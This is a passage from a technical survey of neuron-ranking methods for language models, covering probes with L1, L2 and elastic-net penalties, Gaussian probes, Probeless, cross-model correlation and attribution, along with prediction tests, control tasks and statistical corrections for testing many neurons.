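A probe takes a neuron's spread into account, but whether a probe with an L1 penalty on raw activations puts B ahead of A depends on the penalty's strength. Suppose the software averages the prediction loss over the verbs. When all the weights are zero, the probe gives every verb a 50% chance of being past. Raising one neuron's weight slightly then reduces the loss at a rate equal to a quarter of the difference between the neuron's two averages, and raises the penalty at a rate of λ₁. The neuron gets a nonzero weight only if the loss falls faster than the penalty rises.

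The gain is 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B and C, so only A has a nonzero weight when λ₁ = 0.3. Lowering λ₁ to 0.01 reverses the ranking. B and C then share a weight of about 8, and A's weight is about 0.02.

At high penalties, then, an L1 probe on raw activations first selects the neuron that Probeless ranks highest. This may partly explain why the two methods often agree. In one of Fan and colleagues' comparisons, Probeless and the elastic net shared 66% of their top neurons.

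If the researcher first divides each neuron's activations by their overall standard deviation, the gains become about 0.10 for A and 0.49 for B and C, and A no longer comes first. Zou and Hastie (2005), who introduced the elastic net in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, put all predictors on a common scale before applying the penalty.

In the example, the probe's poor accuracy at λ₁ = 0.3 would show that the penalty is too strong. Accuracy is a weaker guide on real data. Dalvi and colleagues tried a grid of penalties for part-of-speech tags. Accuracy was 94.01% without a penalty and 93.40% with the values they chose, 0.00001 for both λ₁ and λ₂. Many settings in between did about as well, so they couldn't tell from accuracy alone which ranking was right. Fan and colleagues later used 0.01 for both penalties, a thousand times higher. That isn't necessarily too strong,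 because they had different models and two-class probes, but it shows how little agreement there is on the right value.

### Copies and combinations of neurons

Neurons B and C always have the same value, so the probe's predictions depend only on the sum of their weights. If the best sum is 8, the weights could be 8 and 0, 0 and 8, or 5 and 3. The L1 penalty is the same for all of these, so neither the data nor the penalty determines which neuron gets the weight. The solver may give it to either one, depending on details such as its starting values and the order of its updates.

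With an L2 penalty, the probe divides the weight equally, because weights of 4 and 4 have a sum of squares of 32, while weights of 8 and 0 have a sum of squares of 64. Zou and Hastie proved both results for linear regression, and the same reasoning applies to a logistic probe. The elastic net also divides the weight equally, as long as λ₂ is above zero.

Dividing the weight equally is more stable, but it can lower the rank of duplicated neurons. With ten copies of B, each would get about a tenth of the total weight, and a mediocre neuron without copies could rank above them all. A concept that many neurons carry could then have no neuron near the top of the list. When neurons duplicate one another, a low weight can therefore mean either that a neuron is uninformative or that other neurons carry the same information.

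Exact copies are rare, but strongly correlated neurons have a similar effect. For linear regression with an elastic net, Zou and Hastie showed that if two neurons with correlation ρ have weights of the same sign, the difference between those weights is bounded by a value proportional to √(2(1 − ρ)) / λ₂. This bound is one fifth as large for ρ = 0.98 as for ρ = 0.5. An L1 penalty alone gives no such bound, and the probe tends to keep only one neuron from a correlated group.

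When a linear regression has more predictors than examples, the L1 penalty also selects no more predictors than there are examples. Zou and Hastie had genetics in mind, where a dataset often had thousands of genes and fewer than 100 patients. Neuron studies can have the same imbalance, since a large model may have hundreds of thousands of neurons and a researcher only a few thousand labelled answers.

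A probe can also give a large weight to a neuron that doesn't encode the concept. Suppose neuron D equals the tense signal, +0.5 or −0.5, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5, and neuron E contains only that same noise. D alone is almost useless for predicting tense, and E carries no information about it. But D minus E is exactly the tense signal, so a probe would give the two neurons large weights of opposite sign and rank E as high as D. Probeless would instead give E a score of zero, even though E is needed to read tense reliably from D.

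### Merging the rankings for several labels

A probe for part-of-speech tags has a separate set of weights for each tag. NeuroX merges these into one ranking of neuron groups with the weight-mass algorithm, which Dalvi and colleagues published in 2018. At each step, the algorithm takes, for each tag, the neurons with the largest absolute weights that together make up p% of the tag's total absolute weight. It adds any new neurons to the list as a group, then raises p.

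Antverg and Belinkov objected that the algorithm divides the list equally among the labels. They argued that if ten neurons matter for one label and only two for another, the first ten places would go to five neurons for each label. Three neurons that hardly matter would then rank above five that matter.

The algorithm selects neurons for each label until they hold the same share of that label's weight, so the number of neurons can differ between labels. If the second label's two neurons held all of its weight, no third neuron would enter the list for that label. Unimportant neurons enter the list when much of the weight lies on them, as it can with a weak penalty or an L2 penalty. Suppose the ten important neurons for the first label each hold 5% of its weight, while the two for the second label hold 20% between them and the other 766 neurons share the remaining 80% equally. When p reaches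 25%, the list contains five of the ten important neurons for the first label and about 48 unimportant ones for the second.

Antverg and Belinkov instead ranked neurons by their mean absolute weight across all labels. They found that this worked better in early experiments and suited large sets of labels. However, it can give a low rank to a neuron that has a large weight for only one label. For example, a neuron with a weight of 4 for one of 40 tags and 0 for the rest averages 0.1, so it ranks below a neuron with a weight of 0.2 for every tag.

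### Choosing a set of neurons by its performance

A researcher can also look for the set of neurons that best predicts the labels, instead of reading importance from the weights. This problem is NP-hard in general, which means no known algorithm solves it efficiently. There are about 10⁷⁹ ways to choose 50 of the 768 neurons in a BERT-base layer, far too many to test.

There may be no single correct ranking of neurons. If another neuron, F, predicts tense with 80% accuracy on its own, then F is the best single neuron, but D and E from the earlier example are still the best pair. No ranking can put F first and also put D and E in the first two places, so every neuron ranking is an approximation.

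A common approximation is greedy selection, which starts with the best single neuron and keeps adding the neuron that improves the prediction most. This can still be slow. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, estimated that choosing 50 neurons from 768 would require training about 38,400 probes for each property.

Their solution was a Gaussian probe, which needs training only once. For each label v, it estimates the average activation μ of every neuron and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each neuron varies and how each pair of neurons varies together. It then treats the activations h for that label as a multidimensional bell curve, and computes the probability of a label by Bayes' rule:

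P(v | h) = P(v) N(h; μᵥ, Σᵥ) / (the same product summed over all labels)

Here N is the height of the bell curve at h. To get a probe for neurons 3 and 17, the software keeps only the averages of those two neurons and the matching rows and columns of the covariance matrix. It can therefore test any set of neurons without further training. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues scored each set by its log-likelihood, the sum of the log probabilities that the probe gave to the correct labels on separate data.

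Log-likelihood heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so adding an informative but noisy neuron can lower it even as accuracy rises. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore kept adding neurons, up to 50, even when log-likelihood fell.

For 768 neurons, each label's covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries. If there are fewer examples than neurons, the usual estimate of this matrix fails. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues prevented this by combining the data with a prior, a starting assumption about the averages and covariances.

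The Gaussian probe can find neurons that a linear probe and Probeless miss. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 0 on both past-tense verbs and other verbs, but has a standard deviation of 1 on past-tense verbs and 5 on the others. The neuron would be of little use to a linear probe, and its Probeless score would be 0. The Gaussian probe could use it, because a value near 0 makes past tense more likely and a value near 10 makes it very unlikely.

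In the A, B and C example, the greedy search would start with B or C, since either predicts tense almost perfectly. If it takes B, then C adds no new information and A adds a tiny amount, so in principle A comes second and C last. This ranking is sensible for building a small set of useful neurons, but a reader could easily take C's low rank to mean that C doesn't encode tense.

A greedy search can also miss neurons that are useful only in combination, such as D and E. Antverg and Belinkov note that the search tries every possibility only for the first neuron, so it is more likely to miss the best set as the set grows.

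The bell-curve assumption causes further errors. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that the estimated amount of information sometimes began to fall as they added neurons, which cannot happen with the true amount. In fastText, an older system that gives each word a fixed vector, they also found two dimensions that were informative about grammatical number in Portuguese but did not follow a bell curve. The Gaussian probe had not favoured this pair, which they found only by using a different distribution. The assumption may fit hidden units of feed-forward blocks especially badly, since many of these are close to zero on most tokens.

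Even so, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues expected selecting neurons by performance to be more robust than selecting them by weight, because weights are sensitive to correlated neurons, differences in variance and the penalty. All three affect the example above.

### Ranking without labels

Cross-model correlation, the label-free method from 2018, looks for neurons that recur in separately trained models. Bau and colleagues tested four versions of it on 18 models. Fifteen translated from English, three for each of five target languages, and the other three only copied English text.

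The simplest version, MaxCorr, runs all the models on the same text and gives each neuron its highest correlation with any neuron in another model:

MaxCorr(n) = max |ρ(n, j)|, over all neurons j in the other models

MinCorr finds the neuron's best match in each of the other models and keeps the lowest of these correlations. A neuron whose best matches in two other models have correlations of 0.9 and 0.2 has a MaxCorr of 0.9 and a MinCorr of 0.2. A neuron whose best matches both have correlations of 0.6 scores 0.6 on both MaxCorr and MinCorr, so the two versions rank these neurons in opposite orders.

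The third version uses linear regression to predict a neuron's activations from all the neurons of another model, in case that model spreads the same information over many neurons. The last, SVCCA, compares combinations of neurons between models. It ranks directions in the vector space, so it doesn't show which individual neurons matter.

Scale has no effect on a correlation, and an exact copy of a neuron gets the same score as the original, but the sign of the correlation can affect the score. Bau and colleagues found a tense neuron in an English-to-Arabic model whose correlations with its best matches were 0.66 and 0.57 in the other two Arabic models, but −0.69, −0.58 and −0.48 in the three French ones. They took the absolute value, so they counted the French matches. The related formula in Dalvi and colleagues' 2018 study does not take the absolute value, so it would not count them.

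The main limitation is that the researcher doesn't choose the concept. In one English-to-Spanish model, the top two neurons by MaxCorr mostly tracked the word's position in the sentence, which explained 92% and 88% of their variance. Word identity explained 94% of the third neuron's variance. A researcher interested in tense would have to search the list for a neuron that tracks it. A neuron's rank also varies with the version of the method. In an English-to-Chinese model, a neuron that detected text inside parentheses ranked 5th of 500 by MaxCorr, 37th by regression and 47th by MinCorr.

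Training several copies of a large language model is also expensive. Bau and colleagues suggest using checkpoints from a single training run or models with different architectures instead. However, checkpoints from one run are not independent, so a match between them is weaker evidence.

### Starting from the model's output

Attribution scores start from something the model produces. A researcher chooses an output value F, such as the model's score for "published" minus its score for "publishes", and estimates how much each neuron contributed to it. Integrated gradients moves the neuron's activation in small steps from a baseline value, often zero, to its actual value a. At each step it computes the gradient, the rate at which F changes as the activation changes. The attribution is the average gradient multiplied by the total change in activation:

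attribution = (a − baseline) × average of ∂F/∂a along the path

Layer-wise relevance propagation instead starts with F at the output and works backwards, dividing the value at each layer among the units below according to their contributions. If no later layer used neuron B, a probe could still predict tense from it perfectly, but changing B would not affect F, so its integrated-gradients score would be zero.

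In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) used gradients and relevance propagation to rank rows of weight matrices in models with up to 12 billion parameters. To look for rows related to refusing harmful requests, they measured how strongly the model leaned towards refusal at the end of each prompt. They compared matched harmful and harmless prompts, because attribution on a single prompt would mostly find neurons that help process any prompt. Attribution only estimates a neuron's effect, since gradients describe small changes and relevance propagation divides credit by fixed rules. Intervention tests are needed to check whether the selected neurons really have the effect.

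The 2023 NeuroX paper lists attribution as a planned addition. In their study of hallucination, Cavus and colleagues use a score called CETT, which measures how much a hidden unit contributes to its layer's output. CETT is therefore closer to attribution than to a comparison of averages.

| Method | Training needed | Assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 probe | One probe | A few neurons carry the concept | Keeps an arbitrary neuron from a set of copies |
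| L2 probe | One probe | Groups of correlated neurons carry the concept | Divides the weight among copies, so each ranks low |
| Elastic-net probe | One probe, plus a search for two penalty strengths | Some neurons are specialized and others work in groups | Ranking changes with penalties that give similar accuracy |
| Weight-mass merging | None beyond the probe | Each label deserves an equal share of weight | Ranks one label's unimportant neurons above another's important ones |
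| Gaussian probe with greedy selection | One probe | Activations follow a bell curve, and good sets grow one neuron at a time | Misses neurons with other distributions and useful combinations |
| Probeless | None | A larger difference in averages means greater relevance | Favours neurons with large values |
| Intersection over union | None | Activation above a threshold signals the concept | Depends on the threshold and can favour neurons that are always on |
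| Mean Select | None | The range on concept words is a fair measure of scale | One extreme value can ruin a neuron's score |
| Cross-model correlation | Several language models | Important neurons recur in separately trained models | Finds position or word identity instead of the chosen concept |
| Attribution | None | Gradients or relevance rules reflect real contributions | Gives a misleading estimate when the effect of a change is irregular |

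## Testing a ranking by how well its top neurons predict the concept

Different formulas can rank the same neurons differently, so researchers need a way to check a ranking. Most have measured how accurately a probe predicts the concept using only the top-k neurons. If the ranking is good, the top neurons should predict the concept better than the bottom ones, and a fairly small number of them should do almost as well as the full set. Fan and colleagues described this prediction test in 2023 as the most common in the field.

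The test takes little compute because it uses saved activations. Like any probe, it can only measure what information the activations encode, and the result depends heavily on how the researcher restricts the probe and what they compare the score with.

### Masking and retraining

Researchers can restrict a probe to chosen neurons by masking or retraining. In masking, they train the probe on all the neurons, then set all but the chosen ones to zero in the test data. In retraining, they train a new probe on the chosen neurons alone.

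Dalvi and colleagues did both in their 2018 study of LSTM models. The table shows their results for the translation models, which had about 2,000 neurons, so 10% is about 200. All figures are percentages of words labelled correctly. The last column is a baseline that uses no neurons.

| Labels | All neurons | Masking: top 10% | Masking: bottom 10% | Retraining: top 10% | Retraining: bottom 10% | Word lookup |
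|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English parts of speech | 93.5 | 69.8 | 15.8 | 89.1 | 80.6 | 91.6 |
| French parts of speech | 93.2 | 63.2 | 23.8 | 88.4 | 72.1 | 92.8 |
| German parts of speech | 93.6 | 65.9 | 15.7 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 89.3 |
| English semantic tags | 90.1 | 51.5 | 16.3 | 85.6 | 73.4 | 84.2 |
| French morphology | 88.0 | 25.2 | 17.3 | 73.5 | 65.8 | 89.5 |
| German morphology | 87.3 | 21.8 | 15.7 | 79.3 | 75.4 | 83.7 |

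For English parts of speech, the top neurons score 54 points higher than the bottom ones under masking but only 8.5 points higher after retraining. For French morphology, the same top neurons score 25.2% under masking and 73.5% after retraining.

For example, suppose ten neurons are copies of one another, with the value 3.5 on past-tense verbs and 2.5 on other verbs. A probe gives each a weight of 1 and subtracts 30 from the total, so past-tense verbs score +5 and the others −5. If the researcher masks nine of the neurons, the scores become −26.5 and −27.5, and the probe labels every verb "not past". A new probe trained on the remaining neuron can subtract 3 instead and label every verb correctly. Masking therefore makes the information look as if it were spread over ten neurons when any one of them is enough.

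Masking also makes the bottom neurons look worse than they are. They rank low because the probe gave them very small weights, so when only they are left, the probe's output hardly changes from word to word. On English parts of speech, the bottom 10% scored 15.8% under masking. The probe scored almost as well, 14.3%, when Dalvi and colleagues set the penalties so high that it presumably had no weights left. A ranking by weight would produce much of the gap between top and bottom even if the bottom neurons carried the same information as the top ones, which weakens Dalvi and colleagues' use of the gap as evidence that the ranking was correct.

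The two procedures therefore suggest different answers about how localized part-of-speech information is. Under masking, the top 200 neurons appear to hold far more of the information than the bottom 200, but far less than the full set. Retraining weakens both conclusions, since the top 200 come within 4.4 points of the full set and the bottom 200 within 13. Dalvi and colleagues concluded that the information is distributed across the neurons but skewed towards the top ones, which fits the retraining results well.

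They also noticed that classifiers retrained on the top 10% of neurons scored higher than those retrained on the bottom 10%, by an average of 12.8 points in the translation models and 25.5 points in the language models (not counting morphology). They speculated that translation models spread information more widely, but added that the difference might come from the architecture, because the translation models read text in both directions and the language models in only one. A one-directional model of similar design would also have fewer neurons, so 10% of them would be a smaller set.

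*A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2022) measured how much masking underestimates how well a set of neurons predicts a label. It used normalized mutual information, the share of the uncertainty about the label that the activations remove. This runs from 0 to 1, but an estimate can be negative if the probe makes confident mistakes. For random sets of 100 of the 768 neurons in a multilingual version of BERT, a masked linear probe averaged −0.06 over 29 combinations of language and grammatical property. Probes retrained for each set averaged 0.52 over six combinations. The six combinations were only slightly easier, since another of the paper's probes scored 0.35 on them and 0.31 on the 29.

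That other probe is their own compromise between masking and retraining. Training repeatedly zeroes random sets of neurons, so the probe must learn weights that work for any subset. This takes minutes, while full retraining takes hours, but the probe does slightly worse than an ordinary one when all 768 neurons are available.

### Scores that a word list can match

The word-lookup baseline in the table gives each word the tag it had most often in the training data. Words that did not occur there get the most common tag overall. The baseline uses no neural network and labels 91.6% of English words with the correct part of speech.

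Dalvi and colleagues write that their probes beat this baseline in every case except French parts of speech in the language model, where the probe scored 92.4% and the baseline 92.8%. Their results contain a second exception, French morphology in the translation model (88.0% against 89.5%).

These comparisons are for probes that use all the neurons. Probes retrained on only the top 10% of neurons score below word lookup in ten of the twelve tests on translation and language models, and those retrained on the top 20% do so in nine. The neurons may still carry grammatical information, because the probe has to identify the word from the activations, while the lookup table is given the word directly. But a score below the baseline can't show that the neurons encode anything about grammar beyond the identity of the word. Testing only words whose label depends on context, such as "read", would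 be more informative.

An even simpler baseline is to guess the most common label every time. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that their probe averaged slightly over 65% accuracy on Latin, but guessing the most common label also gives 65%. The mutual information was close to zero. For this reason, they relied more on mutual information than on accuracy.

### How many neurons a concept needs

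Researchers have also used prediction tests to estimate how localized a concept is, by counting the neurons a probe needs. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) did this for BERT, XLNet, and the LSTM and transformer versions of ELMo. They ranked the neurons with an elastic-net probe, then retrained the probe on more and more of the top neurons until its accuracy was within half a point of its accuracy with all the neurons.

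BERT needed about 400 of its 9,984 neurons for parts of speech and semantic tags, about 1,000 for dividing sentences into phrases, and about 1,500 for CCG supertags, which describe a word's syntactic role in detail. Durrani and colleagues concluded that models store information about word forms in fewer neurons than information about syntax.

The counts depend on how much accuracy the researcher is willing to lose. When Durrani and colleagues allowed a loss of two points, BERT needed 250 neurons for parts of speech and 698 for supertags, less than half the earlier number. A probe may also need more neurons for supertags simply because there are far more of them to tell apart than parts of speech. Similarly, Stańczak and colleagues found that grammatical gender needed more neurons in Russian and Polish, which have three genders, than in Arabic and Portuguese, which have two.

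Durrani and colleagues also compared the top 20% of neurons with a random 20% under masking. For parts of speech in BERT, the top neurons scored 90.16% and the random ones 28.45%. For supertags, the scores were much closer, at 75.13% and 71.11%. They took this as a sign that information about syntax is more distributed and redundant.

The gap between their top and bottom neurons is weaker evidence, because they chose the penalties partly to make it large. They scored each pair of penalty strengths as

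score = 0.5 × (A_top − A_bottom) − 0.5 × (A_without penalty − A_with penalty)

where A is accuracy, with A_top and A_bottom measured under masking. This formula rewards penalties that separate the top from the bottom, so a large separation in the final test is partly a result of the selection. It did carry over to new text, since they reported the final figures on data they had kept aside.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues counted neurons with their Gaussian probe for one grammatical property at a time, in the last layer of multilingual BERT. Across 36 languages, about 35 of the 768 neurons held most of the information that the probe could find, and adding more brought little improvement. Two neurons were enough to largely separate past from present tense in English. The older fastText vectors needed only about ten dimensions. (The survey by Sajjad and colleagues puts the figure for fastText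 at two, but the original paper says that two dimensions gave up to half of the information found in 50, and only in some cases.)

The figure of 35 neurons is compatible with the 400 that Durrani and colleagues reported, because a probe for tense in one layer has to separate only two or three labels, while a probe for parts of speech over the whole model has to separate dozens.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) extended this kind of test to the hidden units of feed-forward blocks in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse probes, each limited to k neurons, to detect more than 100 features of text. In early layers, many features were spread over small combinations of neurons that also served other features. Middle layers seemed to have single neurons dedicated to broader features of the context. Larger models needed fewer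 neurons per feature on average, though some features did not follow this trend. Cavus and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to search for hallucination neurons, but did not fix k in advance.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Word lookup shows how well memorizing words could work, but not how easily a particular probe can memorize them. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring this by training the same kind of probe on random labels. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word type in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random, in proportion to how common the tags are. Every occurrence of "published" might be tagged as a preposition, and every occurrence of "the" as a plural noun.

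Because only memorization helps on this control task, Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random labels. They tested two kinds of probe on the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
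| The same network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger network is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe, but this is poor evidence about ELMo because the larger network can memorize almost any labels. Even the linear probe predicted 71.2% of the random tags correctly, which is a lot for a classifier that researchers often chose for its simplicity.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggested the first layer's slightly higher score might come from easier access to each word's identity.

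Durrani and colleagues measured selectivity for sets of neurons. For parts of speech in BERT, it was 14.45 with all 9,984 neurons and 31.68 with the top 400. They took this as evidence that the selected neurons involve less memorization. The probe may memorize less, but the increase is weak evidence for the ranking, because a probe with 400 inputs has far fewer weights to memorize with, whichever neurons it uses. Testing the ranking would require comparing the top 400 with random sets of 400, which might also raise selectivity.

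*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks themselves, arguing that giving each word type a single label removes the ambiguity of real language and makes the task rather trivial. No method can do better on it than a table with no learned parameters that returns each word's label from the training data. This is the same procedure as Dalvi and colleagues' word lookup, applied to random tags.

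*Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives evidence that accuracy on a control task depends on the language model as well as the probe. Control accuracy fell substantially for all three probing methods tested when a model with random weights replaced the trained one. A trained model evidently makes words easier to recognize, which helps any probe memorize labels. Low selectivity may therefore mean that the probe is too flexible, or that the activations identify words very clearly.

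A high selectivity score also doesn't rule out that a probe is detecting only spelling. A probe for past tense that only detects the ending "-ed" would do well on the real task, because most past-tense verbs have that ending, and badly on the control task, because the random labels are unrelated to spelling. Its selectivity would therefore be high. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", which is too strong in such cases. Irregular verbs and words such as "bed" are still a better test of whether the probe detects tense or spelling.

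Researchers still use control tasks despite these problems. For example, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses one for part-of-speech tagging. This is reasonable as long as readers treat selectivity as a check on whether a probe has memorized individual words, not as proof that it has found grammar.

### Separating the probe from the ranking

Most early studies used the same probe to rank neurons and to test the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov pointed out that the score then depends on the quality of the probe as well as the ranking, so a good probe with poorly chosen neurons can outscore a poor probe with excellent ones. If the Gaussian method scores higher than the linear method, the reason may be its ranking, its probe or both.

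They separated the two by testing every ranking with both probes. Their experiment covered nine languages, 13 grammatical attributes such as tense, gender and case, and layers 2, 7 and 12 of multilingual BERT. Not every language has every attribute, so this gave 156 combinations. For each combination, they ranked the neurons by three methods: the weights of a linear probe, greedy selection with a Gaussian probe, and Probeless. They used each ranking in its normal order and in reverse, and added a random ranking, for a total of seven. They then trained a linear probe and a Gaussian probe on the first k neurons of each ranking, for k up to 150.

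A clustering algorithm, set to find three groups, divided the 156 combinations by their pattern of results. Almost half showed the hoped-for pattern, in which all the normal rankings beat the random one and the random one beat all the reversed ones.

In the second pattern, the Gaussian probe was so strong that, beyond a certain number of neurons, it did better with random neurons, or even with a reversed ranking, than the linear probe did with its top neurons. A researcher who compared only the final scores might have wrongly concluded that the reversed ranking was better than the linear probe's ranking.

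The third pattern was the opposite, with the Gaussian probe failing early. Its accuracy sometimes fell as it received more neurons, in some cases below that of guessing the most common label. The linear probe, given neurons in random or reversed rank order, then beat the Gaussian probe given its supposedly best neurons. Antverg and Belinkov's explanation was that, for some attributes, few or no informative neurons have activations that follow a bell curve, a problem that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had already described.

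The Gaussian probe's success in the second pattern seems to come partly from memorization. In all 156 combinations, it was less selective than the linear probe once the number of neurons passed a certain point, whichever ranking it used. Memorization is plausible because the Gaussian probe has many more parameters. For 150 neurons, it estimates 150 averages and 11,325 variances and covariances for every label, while a linear probe has 150 weights and an offset. Most of the part-of-speech combinations followed the second pattern. Many part-of-speech labels, such as pronouns and determiners, cover a small fixed set of words, so memorizing words gives a probe a large advantage.

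All three methods still tend to put informative neurons near the top of their rankings. With the probe held fixed, accuracy was significantly higher for each ranking in its normal order than for random neurons, and higher for random neurons than for the reversed order.

Holding the probe fixed also allows a fairer comparison between ranking methods. With few neurons, the linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own, but with more neurons its own ranking was better. This is to be expected, because the Gaussian ranking comes from a greedy search, which is more likely to miss the best set as the set grows. Probeless usually did worse than both, although it does better in tests that change the neurons inside the model. XLM-R, a second multilingual model, showed very similar patterns in the prediction tests.

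### Random neurons do well too

Fan and colleagues showed how well a retrained probe can predict a concept from arbitrary neurons. They looked for neurons in BERT associated with individual parts of speech, using equal numbers of positive and negative words so that guessing would score 0.5. Then they trained an unregularized linear probe on the neurons that each method selected and averaged the accuracy over all parts of speech and layers.

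| Selection method | 30 neurons | 50 neurons | 70 neurons | 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 probe | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| L1 probe | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Probeless | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Intersection over union | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Random | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

One hundred random neurons predict the concept as well as the 100 selected ones, so the selected neurons' score of 0.92 does not by itself show that the ranking is good. The choice of method also makes little difference with 100 neurons, since the four methods score within 0.03 of one another. The L2 probe's small lead may reflect its similarity to the probe that Fan and colleagues used for the test.

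The L2 probe's neurons beat random ones by 0.14 in accuracy with 30 neurons but by only 0.06 with 100, partly because accuracy can't go above 1. The random sets give wrong predictions for 19% of words with 30 neurons and 8% with 100, compared with 5% and 2% for the probe's neurons. The random sets therefore produce roughly four times as many errors at both sizes, so the ranking remains more useful with 100 neurons than one would conclude from the accuracies alone.

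Fan and colleagues took the random neurons' scores as a sign that the probe memorizes the task. But random neurons would also do well if the information were spread widely across the layer. The table is consistent with both explanations, and a control task on the same random sets would help distinguish them. Other studies have also found evidence of redundancy. In a 2020 study described in Sajjad and colleagues' survey, a classifier given fewer than 10% of a model's neurons kept more than 97% of the performance on several tasks. Random sets have since done well at detecting hallucinations in much larger models.

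A single random set of neurons may predict the concept unusually well or badly, so a fair baseline needs many sets. Stańczak and colleagues, for example, drew 100 of each size.

### Which baselines a prediction test needs

If a retrained probe predicts the concept clearly better from the top-k neurons than from random sets of the same size, those neurons are unusually informative about the concept for that kind of probe. This result is useful to someone who wants a small classifier that takes little compute. Stronger claims require further comparisons, because a high score can have several other explanations.

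| Possible explanation for the result | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| One label is much more common than the others | Guess the most common label every time |
| Most words nearly always have the same label | Use word lookup, and test on words that are ambiguous or absent from the training data |
| The probe memorizes individual words | Train the same probe on a control task, with the same neurons and with random sets |
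| The probe recognizes spelling | Test on irregular forms and misleading endings |
| Almost any set of this size would do | Retrain on many random sets |
| The probe favours the method that produced the ranking | Repeat the test with a different kind of probe |

To show that a concept is localized, a researcher also has to test the neurons that were left out. If a probe can predict tense with 95% accuracy from 30 neurons, those 30 are enough, but the other 738 neurons in the layer might do just as well. The researcher can check this by training a new probe on those 738. Donnelly and Roegiest found that excluding the sentiment neuron did not reduce accuracy.

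## Whether the same neurons would be found again

A search over hundreds of thousands of neurons nearly always returns some neurons, even for a concept the model does not encode. Anyone who wants to use those neurons to monitor or edit a model needs to know whether the search would find the same ones with other sentences, another scoring formula or another trained model.

### How good a useless neuron can look

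Suppose a researcher tests each of the 348,160 hidden units in Gemma 3 4B for a concept and keeps those with p < 0.05. A unit that doesn't carry the concept has about a 5% chance of passing this test, so even if none of the units carries it, about 17,400 will pass.

The same problem affects scores such as AUROC, the chance that a neuron's value is higher on a random positive example than on a random negative one. A useless neuron has a true AUROC of 0.5, but its measured AUROC varies from sample to sample. With n₁ positive and n₀ negative examples, the standard deviation is

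√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₀))

With 100 examples that contain the concept and 100 that don't, the AUROC of a neuron unrelated to the concept has a standard deviation of about 0.041 around 0.5, so any one such neuron will rarely score above 0.6. But among 348,160 independent neurons of this kind, about 43 would score above 0.65 and the best would reach about 0.69, or 0.70 if the researcher also counts neurons that activate less on the concept. With 1,000 examples of each kind, the best would reach only about 0.56.

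Real neurons are correlated, which lowers these maximum scores because there are fewer independent chances of a high score by luck. If the 348,160 units behaved like 10,000 independent ones, the best score would be about 0.66 with 100 examples of each kind. The average number of false finds at p < 0.05 would still be 17,400, but the actual number would vary more, because correlated neurons tend to pass or fail together.

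Correlated examples can make useless neurons score higher than the formula suggests. If the 100 past-tense examples come from only 20 verbs, they contain less information than examples from 100 different verbs would. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a language model represents demographic identity, uses 12 pairs with 20 questions each for every type of identity. Questions within a pair share a persona, so the study computes p-values over the 12 pairs rather than the 240 items.

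### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests. For 348,160 neurons, a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.00000014. With 100 examples of each kind, a neuron would need an AUROC of about 0.72 to pass, so the test would almost always miss a neuron with a true AUROC of 0.60. With 1,000 examples of each kind, the cutoff falls to about 0.57, and the same neuron would nearly always pass.

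The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It tolerates some false finds but limits their expected share of the list, called the false discovery rate. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest j for which

p₍ⱼ₎ ≤ (j / m) q

where q is the acceptable rate, and then keeps the first j neurons. For example, if 700 of the 348,160 neurons have p-values of at most 0.0001, chance alone would account for about 35 of them. That is 5% of 700, so with q = 0.05 the procedure keeps them all.

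These p-values can come from shuffling. The researcher shuffles the labels K times, recomputes the neuron's score each time, and counts how often a shuffled score is at least as high as the real one:

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high) / (K + 1)

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) combines this formula with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to compare the internal representations of pairs of models. The combination works less well for hundreds of thousands of neurons. With 999 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001, so at q = 0.05 the procedure would select no neurons unless at least about 7,000 of them reached that minimum.

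A better option for neurons is to shuffle the labels many times and record only the highest score over all the neurons in each shuffle. If the best neuron's real score beats the highest score in 95% of the shuffles, chance is an unlikely explanation. This takes about 1,000 shuffles, however many neurons there are. It also accounts for correlations between neurons, because shuffling the labels leaves the activations unchanged. *Readable, Faithful, Used* applies this test to its search for the best of 1,089 locations in the model.

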